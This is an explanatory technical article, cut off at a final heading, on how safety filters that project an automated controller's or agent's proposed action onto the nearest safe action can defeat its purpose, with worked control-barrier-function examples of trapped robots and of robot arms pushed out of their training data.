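# How projecting an AI's chosen action onto a safe set can distort what was intended

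## What it means to correct an action to the nearest safe one

A safety filter checks each action that an automated decision-maker proposes before it reaches the machine or software being controlled. If the action satisfies a safety constraint, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter changes it. Engineers put such filters on drones, walking robots and cars, and more recently on language models that operate other software. A common design projects the proposed action onto the set of permitted actions, which means it selects the permitted action closest to the proposed one under some measure of distance.

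The nearest safe action satisfies the constraint by construction, but it may not achieve the purpose of the proposed action. It can even be worse than a safe action further away, or than no action at all. How this happens depends on how distance is measured and on who wanted what from the proposed action.

### Propose, check, execute

Control engineers call the decision-maker a policy, meaning a rule that takes the current state of a system and returns an action. The state is any information that is enough to predict what comes next, such as positions, speeds or account balances. The policy may be a hand-written controller, a neural network or a person with a joystick. It returns a proposed action, and the action the system then takes is the executed action. Any change between the two is a correction.

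Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reviewed a range of designs from separate research communities and found the same parts in each. A monitor judges whether the proposed action is safe, and an intervention scheme alters the action if it is not. Both rely on a fallback policy, a separate rule for acting safely that may never take over. The filter guarantees safety by letting an action through only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards.

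A state is safe only if some way of acting from it avoids failure for all future time. A drone that is a metre from a wall and flying too fast to stop has not failed yet, but it is not safe, because it will fail whatever it does. Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish failure states from the safe set, which contains only safe states. Some authors also use "safe set" for actions. Here it means a set of states, and the permitted actions are those the constraint allows in a given state, usually because they keep the next state inside the safe set.

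### Replacement, projection and blocking

Once the monitor has rejected a proposed action, the simplest intervention is to execute whatever the fallback policy prescribes instead. In the version that restricts the original policy least, engineers first compute, for every state, the margin from failure that the best possible control can guarantee from then on. If the proposed action leads to a state where that margin is zero or more, the filter executes it. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which describes a filter for robot manipulation, notes that such a fallback policy disregards the task entirely. Switching can also make a machine jitter, because a policy that keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set gains and loses control many times in quick succession.

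With projection, the policy still determines the general direction of the action. To avoid hard switching, the same manipulation filter draws candidate actions (200 in a block-stacking task), discards those that score below a safety threshold and executes the remaining candidate nearest to the proposal. If no candidate passes, it switches to the average action of a policy trained for safety, so one system can use both projection and switching. Predictive safety filters apply the same idea to plans. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that such a filter checks whether a proposed command leaves open a backup trajectory that ends in a known safe region. If it doesn't, the filter selects the closest command that leaves one.

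Blocking means not executing a proposed action and not substituting another. This is common for language-model agents, where there is often no meaningful action halfway between two others. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, a guard model labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. It blocks the last two kinds and returns a short explanation so the agent can propose another action. The guard rules in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) similarly check an agent's requests to outside programs. They can pass a request, block it or return corrective feedback, such as a note that a required parameter is missing.

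Hsu and colleagues have no separate category for blocking, but it fits their scheme as a replacement whose fallback is to do nothing. Blocking is therefore sound only where inaction is safe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI agent driving a car at speed towards an obstacle. If a guard blocks the agent's output, the car carries on and hits the obstacle.

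### Why engineers want the smallest change

The main attraction is that safety and performance become separate jobs. Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter exists in principle. Whatever the policy proposes, such a filter ensures that the executed action is safe wherever a safe action exists, and it leaves proposals that are already safe unchanged. One team can then build the filter without knowing the task, another can build the policy without worrying about safety, and the same filter can be reused with the next policy.

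Runtime enforcement in computer security has nearly the same two requirements. A monitor watches a running program and changes its behaviour when the program would otherwise break a security policy. Bielova and Massacci (2011) call the requirements transparency (leaving good executions alone) and soundness (amending bad ones).

Neither version specifies which safe action should replace an unsafe one, so any safe action would satisfy the two requirements. Taleb, Halle and Khoury (2023) criticize earlier work on enforcement for offering no way to choose the best replacement when several valid ones exist. Projection chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one, which requires no knowledge of the task. The reasoning is that the proposed action already reflects the policy's information about the task, so a nearby action should preserve most of it. This is a reasonable guess when an action's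 value declines gradually, and at the same rate in every direction, with distance from the proposal, but nothing in the filter checks whether the guess is right.

### Control barrier functions

The best-known projection filters use control barrier functions. A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is zero or more for safe states and negative for all others. The filter limits how fast this number may fall as the system nears the edge of the safe set.

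The standard form applies to systems whose motion depends on the action in a simple way:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the action, for example a set of motor commands. The term f(x) describes how the system drifts without any input, and g(x) describes how the input pushes it. Write h for the barrier function, so that the safe set is every x with h(x) ≥ 0. An action satisfies the barrier condition if

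∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇h(x) points in the direction in which h rises fastest, so the first term is the rate at which h changes when the system takes action u. The function α is strictly increasing and equals zero at zero. The condition requires that h fall no faster than α(h(x)). The system can therefore move toward the edge quickly when it is far inside the safe set, but only slowly when it is close to the edge, and on the edge h must not fall at all. The function h is a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one action that meets the condition.

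Write p for the proposed action. The filter then solves, many times a second:

minimise ½‖u − p‖² over u, subject to the barrier condition

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The factor of one half only tidies the algebra.

For example, a cart moves along a track towards a wall at the 10-metre mark, and the action is its speed. Let h be the distance left to the wall, and let α(h) be h times a rate of one per second. The condition then limits the cart's speed, in metres per second, to the remaining distance in metres. The limit is 2 metres per second at the 8-metre mark, 0.5 at 9.5 metres, and zero at the wall. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second at the 8-metre mark, the filter reduces it to 2. It leaves a proposal of 1 metre per second unchanged.

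Because the condition is linear in u and the objective is a simple bowl shape, a computer solves the problem very fast. With one barrier and no limits on the input there is even a formula, which Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, write out. If the proposal meets the condition, the correction is zero. Otherwise, with plain Euclidean distance, let s be the amount by which the proposal misses the condition, and let d = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x), the direction in action space that raises h fastest. The executed action is

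u = p + s·d / ‖d‖²

The filter moves the proposed action, p, straight towards the safe set, only as far as needed to reach it. The barrier, the system's motion and p determine the direction and size of this correction, so the goal affects it only through p. Mestres and colleagues show that a controller that always reached its goal can fail to do so once a filter corrects its actions, and may come to rest somewhere else.

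Finding a valid h is hard, and Hsu and colleagues say existing methods work only for restricted classes of systems. The difficulties below arise even when h is valid.

### When the nearest action is a bad one

In an invented example, an agent proposes to buy 10 units of a good and sell 10 at the same time, so that the two sides cancel. Each matched pair earns 1, and each unmatched unit loses 2. A rule caps buying at 6. The action has two components, the amount bought and the amount sold, and the distance between actions is the straight-line distance.

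| Action | Permitted? | Distance from proposal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10, sell 10 (the proposal) | No | 0 | 10 |
| Buy 6, sell 10 | Yes | 4 | −2 |
| Buy 6, sell 6 | Yes | 5.7 | 6 |
| Do nothing | Yes | 14.1 | 0 |

The projection changes only what the rule forbids, so it cuts buying to 6 and leaves selling at 10. The six matched pairs add 6 and the four unmatched units subtract 8, for a total value of −2. Buying 6 and selling 6 is the best action the rule allows, but it is further from the original action because it also reduces selling, which the rule doesn't restrict. Even blocking the trade, for a value of 0, would have been better than projecting it.

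The fall from 10 to −2 has two causes. The constraint accounts for the drop from 10 to 6, the difference in value between the best action overall and the best permitted one. Any filter that enforces the cap loses at least this much. The projection accounts for the further drop from 6 to −2, because the filter executes the nearest permitted action when a better one is available. In this example the second loss is twice the first, and the cap does not require it. People who compare a filtered system only with an unfiltered one see the total loss, and may blame the safety rule for the part caused by how the filter applied it.

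*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) makes the general point for policies that learn by trial and error. Such a policy often estimates a value for each action in each state, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it, and proposes the action with the highest value. Projection leaves a safe proposal unchanged but replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action, which is in general not the best safe action. Instead of projecting, the paper proposes searching the safe actions directly for the one with the highest estimated value, which in the trade would give buy 6, sell 6.

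Searching the permitted actions for the one with the highest estimated value can be slow, because estimated value may have many peaks and valleys. The distance problem typically has one lowest point, which a solver can find in well under a millisecond. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) keeps the projection but changes how distance is measured, so that a step in a direction where value drops steeply counts as longer than an equal step where value hardly changes. The weights come from the curvature of the value function at the proposed action. If value is exactly quadratic and the proposal is the best unconstrained action, the weighted projection gives the best safe action. Otherwise a gap may remain, and the bound on it grows with the cube of the distance over which the analysis has to hold. In a simulated quadrotor flight, the weighted filter followed the reference path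 more closely near obstacles than the Euclidean one did.

The same idea undoes most of the damage to the trade. Suppose we add to the squared distance nine times the square of the difference between the change in buying and the change in selling. When buying must fall by 4, the nearest permitted action now cuts selling by 3.6, and the result (buy 6, sell 6.4) is worth 5.2.

But someone had to supply the weight of nine, or at least know that mismatches harm the task badly. Lin and Xu obtain their weights from a learned value function and acknowledge that their results depend on how accurate that function is near the proposed action. In *Constrained Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems via Approximate HJB*, Alipour Shahraki and Lessard (2026) keep the barrier condition but drop closeness, choosing the permitted action that scores highest on an approximate measure of task value. All of these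 methods give up some modularity. The safety constraint can stay the same, but the correction now depends on an estimate of task value, so a new task needs a new estimate.

### Small corrections that add up

The projection also minimizes the change to each action separately. The overall change may still be large, because an action that is safe now can lead to a state where only large corrections will keep the system safe.

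Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, measured how much safety filters changed the proposed commands in a simulated flight past two spherical obstacles. They summed the squared difference between proposed and executed commands over 90 steps, then averaged the totals from 100 starting points. The ordinary barrier filter averaged 200.5. A second filter, which used a neural network to estimate how much correction still lay ahead and weighed this estimate against the size of the present change, averaged 101.3. A third, which planned 15 steps ahead at each step, averaged 83.8 but took about 25 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.3 for the learned filter and 0.3 for the ordinary one.

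One run shows how looking ahead reduces the total correction. At the start, the proposed command is permitted, so the ordinary filter passes it unchanged. The look-ahead filter alters it slightly, a correction of 0.72, but over the whole flight its corrections total 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the ordinary filter. The closest approach to an obstacle also widens, from about 6 centimetres to 22. However, the look-ahead filter is less transparent because it corrects proposals that were already safe. The experiment used a single arrangement of obstacles and measured correction, not task value. Every filter reached the goal safely from every start. The results are evidence that the ordinary filter corrects more than necessary, but they don't show that it makes the task fail.

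Sometimes the nearest safe action is undefined because no safe action exists. If a robot is shoved hard enough, for example, every available command may lead to a collision. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) handles this by training the filter on a weighted sum of the squared change to the proposed action and the predicted harm beyond a safe level. With a heavy weight on harm, the filter behaves much like a projection when safe actions exist and moves towards the least harmful action when none do. Under a strong push, the paper's humanoid robot gave up its balance and fell away from the space that represented a person.

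### Proposals made with the filter in mind

Projection can hurt performance only when the filter changes an action, so a policy that already proposes the best permitted action loses nothing. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this. They treat the filter as part of the environment and let the policy learn from what happens after correction. If the filter is perfect in the sense above, the best policy in this filtered environment performs exactly as well as the best safe policy in the original one.

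In the trade example, an agent that trains with the cap in place learns to propose 6 and 6, which brings 6, rather than 10 and 10, which brings −2 after the filter changes it. The filter leaves 6 and 6 unchanged, so the agent still loses what the cap rules out but no longer loses anything to the projection.

The theorem concerns the performance that learning can eventually reach, and it assumes a filter that never blocks a safe action. Hsu and colleagues point out that nobody can compute such a filter for most robots of practical interest. Approximate filters can still do well. Zhang and colleagues trained their humanoid's walking policy through a learned filter and kept 97% of the return it earned without one, at a safety rate of 99.95%, so constraint and correction together reduced the return by about 3%. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that was trained without a filter and fitted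 with one afterwards. It also doesn't cover how easily a policy learns when its proposals keep changing before execution. That question also matters for shields, which are related devices that override a learning agent based on a formal specification.

### Whose intent, and which part is at fault

A correction can frustrate two intents. The proposer's intent is the outcome the proposal was meant to bring about, which in the case of the trade is a profit on matched pairs. The designers' intent is what the people who built the system and wrote its rules wanted from it.

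If the firm capped buying because it was short of cash, buying 6 and selling 10 respects the reason for the cap but disrupts the plan for the trade. If the firm capped buying to limit its exposure to price changes, the corrected action follows the cap but creates the risk the cap was meant to prevent. The original proposal carried no such exposure because the two sides cancelled, whereas the corrected one leaves the firm having sold four units more than it bought.

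The two intents also differ when the proposal is bad. If an attacker has taken over an agent, or the agent has misread its instructions, the designers want its intent to fail. A correction that stays as close as possible to the proposal preserves as much of that intent as the constraint allows, so the value of staying close depends on how good the proposal is.

Some bad outcomes come from a badly drawn safe set rather than from the correction itself. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case of a robot that is safe because it never moves, and prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies a subtler problem in filters that judge safety from a compressed encoding of sensor data and either accept a proposed action or apply a backup. If a safe situation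 and a dangerous one have the same encoding, the filter must treat the same proposed action alike in both, so it can avoid the danger only by also rejecting the action where it is safe.

A rough test is to check the value of the best permitted action. If that value is low, a better correction will not help, and the designers need to redraw the safe set or accept a poor result. If the best permitted action is good but the executed one is bad, the problem is the correction. In the trade example, the best permitted action is worth 6, which suggests the correction is the problem. But if the firm was really worried about exposure, the cap is also the wrong rule, because it forbids a harmless trade and permits a risky one.

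The distinction between the two faults is not perfectly sharp. One could add a second rule, that the amounts bought and sold must be equal, and leave the projection unchanged. The nearest action that satisfies both rules is then to buy 6 and sell 6. Whether to call this a repair of the safe set or of the correction is partly a matter of taste, but it works only if someone thinks to include the rule that the two amounts must match.

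## A robot that stops beside an obstacle and never reaches its goal

A barrier filter can permanently stop a robot even when a safe route to its goal exists. Control engineers call this stopping point an undesired equilibrium. It is a point away from the goal where the filtered system comes to rest, although the unfiltered system would have kept moving. This can happen even if the controller works as its designers intended and, without the obstacle, would bring the robot to the goal from any starting point. If the safe set is all positions outside the obstacle, the filter can keep the robot in that set at every step and still prevent it from reaching the goal.

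### Where the correction cancels the command

The filter adds a correction v to the proposed action p. Mestres and colleagues write the correction for a general measure of distance, in which a matrix G sets how much a change in each part of the action counts. If p misses the barrier condition by an amount s, the correction is

v = s·G⁻¹d / (dᵀG⁻¹d)

where d is again gᵀ∇h and h is the barrier function. With ordinary straight-line distance, G is the identity matrix and drops out.

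An undesired equilibrium can lie only on the edge of the safe set. While the filter is correcting, h falls exactly as fast as the barrier condition allows, so its rate of change is −α(h). At rest h does not change at all, which means that α(h) is zero and therefore h is too. For the robot to stay at such a point x*, the correction must also cancel the motion that the proposed action would have caused:

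h(x*) = 0 and f(x*) + g(x*)p(x*) = δ·g(x*)G⁻¹g(x*)ᵀ∇h(x*), for some δ < 0

Mestres and colleagues prove that a point away from the goal is an undesired equilibrium exactly when it meets these two conditions. If the robot moves at whatever velocity the controller commands, and distance is measured in the ordinary way, the second condition means that the command points into the obstacle at a right angle to its surface. At the obstacle's edge, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle. At x* that part is the whole command, so the robot stops.

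The function α does not appear in the conditions because it is zero on the edge. Changing α to let the robot approach the edge faster will make it stop sooner, but in the same place. Replacing h with any other valid barrier function for the same safe set also leaves the resting points unchanged.

### A round obstacle, worked in full

The goal is at the origin, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0). The robot moves at the commanded velocity, and h(x, y) = (x − 2)² + y² − 1. On the disc's edge, the filter removes the inward part of the command and keeps the part along the edge, so the robot slides round the disc.

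Write a position on the edge as (2 + cos θ, sin θ), so that θ = 0 is the point (3, 0), on the far side of the disc from the goal. Let the command be (−x, −ky), where k sets how hard the controller steers towards the x-axis. The part of this command along the edge gives the sliding speed:

θ̇ = (2 + cos θ) sin θ − k sin θ cos θ = sin θ (2 + (1 − k) cos θ)

This holds wherever the command points into the disc. Elsewhere on the edge the filter does nothing and the robot drives away.

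With k = 1, the command (−x, −y) points straight at the goal, and the robot slides around the disc at a speed of 2 sin θ. This speed is zero at (3, 0), so a robot that arrives exactly along the axis stops there. At any other angle, the robot slides away from (3, 0). A small offset grows in proportion to e²ᵗ, so an offset of 0.001 radians reaches 1 radian in about 3.5 time units. The robot leaves the disc at 120 degrees, where the straight line to the goal is tangent to the disc. A real robot, with some noise in its motors, would pause at (3, 0) and then go around the disc.

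Now let k = 5, so that the command is (−x, −5y). A designer might choose this to correct sideways errors quickly, and without the obstacle it reaches the goal from everywhere. The sliding speed becomes

θ̇ = 2 sin θ (1 − 2 cos θ)

This is zero at θ = 0 and where cos θ = ½, at 60 degrees to either side. Between those angles the bracket is negative, so the robot slides back towards (3, 0) from both directions. Near that point the offset shrinks in proportion to e⁻²ᵗ, so a small nudge no longer frees the robot. The other two resting points are (2.5, 0.866) and (2.5, −0.866). At the first, the command is (−2.5, −4.33), which points at the disc's centre. Both points are unstable, because a robot slightly closer to the axis slides back to (3, 0) and one slightly further away goes round the disc.

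Which way the robot slides depends on where its command, extended in a straight line, meets the x-axis. From (x, y), the command (−x, −5y) meets the axis at 0.8x. The command pushes the robot along the edge towards the axis if that point is on the robot's side of the disc's centre, and away from the axis if it is beyond the centre. The direction changes where 0.8x = 2, or x = 2.5. For a general k, the line meets the axis at x(1 − 1/k), so (3, 0) becomes a trap when k exceeds 3.

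Robots that start far from the disc can also get stuck. On the uncorrected path, y shrinks as the fifth power of x, so nearly every robot coming from the right is close to the axis when it reaches the disc. If the filter acts only very near the edge, a robot that starts at x = 5 must begin about 28 units off the axis to get past.

At (3, 0), the constraint forbids only velocities that point into the disc, so the robot could move sideways. It stops because the filter makes the smallest allowed change to the command, which is (−3, 0) there. Standing still changes the command by 3, whereas moving sideways at speed 1 would change it by √10, or about 3.16. The filter therefore keeps the robot still from then on.

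### How many resting points, and of what kind

The disc shows two kinds of undesired equilibrium. A trap draws in every robot that starts near it. A saddle draws robots in along one direction and pushes them away along another, so in the plane only robots that start on a particular curve end up there.

For a system with two state variables and one bounded obstacle in a single piece, Mestres and colleagues prove that the undesired equilibria include one more saddle than traps, so their total is odd. The proof assumes that every undesired equilibrium is either a saddle or a trap. The disc fits this rule, with one saddle when k = 1 and two saddles and one trap when k = 5. If the safe set is bounded and in one piece, as when the robot must stay inside a room, there are as many traps as saddles, so the total is even and may be zero.

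No continuous controller can steer a system safely to the goal from every point around a bounded obstacle, as Mestres and colleagues note from older work on robot navigation. Some starting points lead the robot round the left side and others round the right, and on the boundary between them it takes neither route. At best, an engineer can design the controller so that the obstacle creates only a single saddle point.

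A robot can get trapped even without an awkward obstacle. In one of the paper's examples, the robot must stay inside a circle of radius √10 centred at (0, 2), and its goal is the origin. The safe set is convex, so the straight line from any safe position to the goal is safe. But the controller, whose command at (x, y) is (−5x + 8y, −2x + 3y), steers the robot along a wide curve towards the goal. At (3, 3), on the boundary, it commands (9, 3), which points directly away from the circle's centre, so the robot stays stuck there.

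In another example, the command does point straight at the goal, but the obstacle is shaped like a peanut, and a robot that enters the dent on the far side stays there. A flat stretch of edge can produce a line of resting points. In the paper's one-input system, every point from (−2, 0) to (−1, 0) is an undesired equilibrium for every linear controller that would reach the goal without a filter.

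How much the choice of controller can help depends on the system and the obstacle. In *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) studied linear systems with two state variables and a round or elliptical obstacle. With one input, these systems always have exactly one undesired equilibrium, a saddle. With two independent inputs, they can have up to three, but the engineer can always compute a linear controller that leaves a single saddle.

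A linear controller is usually specified by how fast errors die away, but these decay rates do not determine whether the robot gets trapped. For any two decay rates, Mestres and colleagues construct one controller that produces a trap beside a disc and another that does not. In the example above, the command (−5x, −y) has the same two rates as (−x, −5y), with the directions swapped, and it leaves only the saddle at (3, 0).

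For some obstacles, changing the controller's gains doesn't remove the trap. Mestres and colleagues describe a system with a single input and a cup-shaped obstacle whose open side faces away from the goal. Every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal has a trap on the cup's inner wall. Their argument does not establish whether a nonlinear controller could avoid it.

### Paths that run away or go round forever

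A filtered system can also fail without coming to rest. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) studies linear systems with one flat constraint, such as a limit on speed. The corrected system switches between two sets of linear equations, one for when the filter is idle and one for when it acts. The eigenvalues of the matrix in the second set are rates of growth or decay along particular directions, and a positive real eigenvalue means growth.

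If that matrix is invertible, an undesired equilibrium exists exactly when the number of positive real eigenvalues is odd. Even one positive real eigenvalue makes some paths diverge to infinity along the edge of the safe set, so an undesired equilibrium in this setting always comes with such paths. The equilibrium is also unstable, so the practical danger is that the system drifts away without limit.

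The paper gives a sufficient condition for the system to approach the goal exponentially fast from every starting point. The condition is that all eigenvalues of the active-filter matrix have negative real parts and that its product with the idle-filter matrix has no negative real eigenvalue. Even if the system would converge under each set of equations alone, switching between them can prevent convergence. When there are complex eigenvalues with positive real parts, the system may or may not converge. In simulations of two such systems with three variables, one always returned to the goal, while some paths of the other diverged.

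When a system has several inputs, an engineer can search for a controller that meets the condition by solving a pair of matrix inequalities, which is a standard computation. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames tested the condition on a model of a mid-size aircraft at 25,000 feet, with two inputs, aileron and rudder, and a roll rate limit of 0.4 radians per second. A controller from a standard design method already met the condition. When a system has only one input, adjusting the controller's gains, the filter's rates or the distance measure cannot change whether the undesired equilibrium exists or whether positive real eigenvalues produce runaway paths.

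Some of these failures belong to the constraint and not to the projection. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give a small example with three state variables and one input:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃

The safety rule is that x₁ must not be negative. Without the filter, the controller reaches its target for both a = −1 and a = 1. With the filter, the system still settles when a = −1, but when a = 1, x₃ grows without limit while x₁ stays safely above zero.

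For a = 1, the difference x₃ − x₁ changes at the rate (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁. If x₁ is never negative, a positive difference grows at least exponentially, whatever the input is. When the difference starts out positive, no controller can both obey the rule and keep the system bounded, so choosing better among the permitted actions would not help. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter on this system.

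In the model of a pole balanced on a cart, by contrast, the projection causes the failure. The pole must stay within 60 degrees of upright. The controller applies only a torque between cart and pole. Unfiltered, it would move the pole past the limit on the way to 55 degrees. The filter prevents this by pushing on the cart, an input the controller never uses. The model has no drag, so the momentum from that push remains after the danger has passed, and the cart drifts away. With a second condition that made the filter cancel the leftover momentum, the pole reached 55 degrees within the limit and the cart stayed put.

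A path can also settle into a limit cycle, a closed loop that it repeats forever. With two state variables and a finite number of obstacles, Mestres and colleagues show that an engineer can rule out limit cycles by setting α(h) = ah with a large enough a. In three dimensions, this may not work. Their example is close to a three-dimensional version of the disc example. The obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0), and the uncorrected motion shrinks x at rate 1 and the sideways coordinates at rate 6 while turning about the x-axis. In the flat version with k = 6, the two unstable resting points lie at x = 2.4. In three dimensions they become a ring, and the turning motion carries the robot round it. The ring exists for every choice of h and α. It is as unstable as the points it replaces, so a small push sends the robot either towards the goal or into the trap at (3, 0, 0).

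### Smallest now or best over the whole run

Each of these filters makes the smallest change at every instant, but that may not be best over the whole run. In *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, Krstic (2021) looked for a sensible long-run objective that the standard filter would minimise, and concluded that the filter is optimal only "in a myopic sense", at each state taken separately. A language model that must write in a required format has the same problem when it chooses one token at a time.

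Krstic also found that multiplying the correction by two or more makes the filter optimal over an infinite run, under an objective that rewards distance from danger and penalises departures from the proposed action. For the cart that approached a wall with a proposed speed of 3 metres per second, doubling the correction lowers the speed from 2 to 1 at the 8-metre mark, and from 0.5 to −2 at 9.5 metres. The cart settles 1.5 metres from the wall and backs away if it is any closer.

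Krstic constructed the cost function to fit the doubled filter. Its penalty for departing from the proposal is infinite when the proposal is already safe, and shrinks the more the proposal violates the barrier condition. The function does not reward reaching a goal. Krstic explicitly sets stability aside, partly because an operator may command a target outside the safe set.

Doubling the correction therefore doesn't help the robot behind the disc reach its goal. The correction there points directly away from the disc's centre, so making it larger doesn't change the robot's sideways motion. With the command (−x, −5y) and α(h) = 10h, the robot still stops on the axis, at about (3.17, 0) instead of (3, 0), which is farther from the disc but no nearer to the goal.

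### What the remedies can remove

The setting α is the easiest to change but the weakest remedy. A steeper α can rule out limit cycles in the plane and, when the edge of the safe set is bounded, can keep every path that starts in a chosen bounded region from diverging. It can't move an undesired equilibrium or turn a stable one into a saddle point.

Changing the distance measure can help more. If the filter for the disc counts a squared sideways change half as much as a squared forward change, the sliding speed near (3, 0) under the command (−x, −5y) goes from about −2θ to about +θ. The filter now adds more sideways motion as it holds the robot back, so the trap becomes a saddle and the two extra resting points disappear. But (3, 0) remains a resting point for a robot exactly on the axis, and the right weights depend on the controller and on where the obstacle lies. With a single input, the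 weights have no effect because the action can change in only one direction.

Engineers can also adjust the controller, the rate in α and the distance measure together. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) does this by training and tests the method on a circular obstacle, with robots starting from points on a ring around it. Before training, robots that started on part of the ring got stuck at the obstacle's edge. After training, all the plotted paths reached the goal. One unstable equilibrium probably remained, since the theory requires one for a linear controller.

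A more thorough approach is to match the controller and the safe set so that the filter never needs to correct an action. Engineers often prove that a controller works by finding a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that the controller always reduces. Mestres and colleagues show that if the safe set is exactly the region where this function stays below some level, the filter makes no corrections and creates no resting points. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives such a controller for linear systems with a flat constraint. This cannot work from every starting point around a bounded obstacle, because the filter would make no corrections only if the controller already avoided the obstacle.

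The filter can also require each executed action to bring the system closer to the goal. This requirement stopped the cart from drifting, but it can conflict with the safety requirement. Choi and colleagues note that engineers then usually relax the progress requirement, which gives up the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues add that some filters of this type create resting points in the interior of the safe set, where the simpler filter has none.

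Planning ahead deals with the cause more directly. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) criticises the usual filter for ignoring conflicts between safety and performance that develop later. It also points out that the plan must be used to choose a good action as well as to certify safety. A related proposal, *Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (2026), puts safety into the long-run cost through a term that grows without limit as the system nears the edge of the safe set.

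For the robot at (3, 0), even minimising the total correction would work better than minimising the correction at each instant. If the robot stays there, the filter must cancel a command of size 3 forever, and the total grows without limit. A detour needs larger corrections for a while and then none. A filter that minimised the total over a long enough run would take the detour, though a short horizon might not extend past the 60-degree points, where the command starts to help. A planner can also pick a side when both are equally good. The result that some starts must fail applies only to continuous controllers, so it doesn't cover a planner whose choice can jump from left to right.

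The look-ahead filter that Autenrieb and colleagues tested is designed to reduce this total correction. It keeps the barrier condition as a strict requirement, so under the paper's assumptions a poor estimate of future corrections can't make the system unsafe. The ordinary filter never got stuck in their simulated flights, so the results don't show whether looking ahead can help a system that would otherwise get stuck.

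Planning also cannot help when no safe path reaches the goal. In the three-variable system with a = 1, no plan that keeps x₁ from going negative can bring x₃ back once it exceeds x₁. Choi and colleagues solved this case by giving the system a second input that acts directly on x₃ and requiring the filter to use it.

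## A trained robot arm pushed into situations it has never seen

The controller that stopped behind the disc would have reached its goal from any starting point in an empty room, so its next command still made sense wherever the filter moved the robot. But a robot arm that has learned a task by imitating people proposes good actions only in situations that resemble its training data. A filter can therefore move the arm to a safe position from which its next proposed actions are poor.

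Intent here means the proposer's intent, such as putting a block into a box.

### Policies learned from demonstrations

People first perform the task many times, usually by steering the arm remotely, while a computer records camera images, joint angles and commands. The policy then learns to predict the commands from the images and joint angles. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise from them in steps until they form a series of actions that a demonstrator might have chosen in the same situation. Flow matching is a closely related method. Vision-language-action models also take a written instruction. *TempoVLA* (2026) explains that engineers make these models by training large vision-language models on robot demonstrations.

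Most of these policies return a chunk of several consecutive actions. The robot executes the first few, and the policy then predicts a new chunk from a new observation. According to Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, this makes the actions fit together better and the robot work faster. In their diffusion policy for a real arm, each chunk has 16 actions, and the arm executes six of them in a fifth of a second before the policy predicts again. According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), executing more of each chunk makes the robot slower to react, while executing less makes it jerkier, because successive chunks may follow different routes.

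Demonstrators mostly record the task going well, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover from an odd position. A small error takes the arm somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the model's next prediction is slightly worse, and the errors can grow. Engineers call situations unlike those in the training data "out of distribution".

A robot policy can usually cope with a single disturbance. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten published policies in simulation by changing something during a task, such as moving an object or shifting the camera. Success on the current instruction fell by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. The change then stayed in place, and even policies that had completed that instruction were 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one.

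### How a safe correction spoils the next proposal

A safety filter can disturb the arm many times in a row. Suppose a person reaches across the table while the arm is moving towards a block. A barrier filter will often push the arm sideways. The arm leaves the routes the demonstrators took, and its cameras show the table from a height or angle missing from the training data. The policy predicts its next chunk of actions from this image, and the prediction is poor. If those actions are also unsafe, the filter corrects them too and may push the arm even further from those routes.

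An invented example shows why the filter makes the arm swerve instead of stop. The proposed velocity is (20, 0), meaning 20 centimetres per second forward and 0 to the left. A hand is ahead and to the right, and the direction pointing away from it is (−0.6, 0.8). The arm is already as close to the hand as the rule allows, so it must not move any closer. At the proposed velocity, it would approach the hand at 12 centimetres per second, so the projection adds 12 × (−0.6, 0.8), giving an executed velocity of (12.8, 9.6). This changes the proposal by 12 centimetres per second, whereas stopping would change it by 20.

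If the demonstrators always stayed within 2 centimetres of a straight line, the arm moves outside the range of its training data in about a fifth of a second. Stopping would have kept it on the line, and is the better choice if the hand will soon move away, even though it is further from the proposed action than the one the filter picks. Behind the disc, standing still was the nearest permitted action, but it was the wrong one. The filter minimises only the distance between the proposed action and the permitted one, while the quality of the next proposal depends on how far the next observation is from the training data.

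Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *VLSA* that their barrier filter sometimes moved the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically and failed to recover.

### Braking along the intended path

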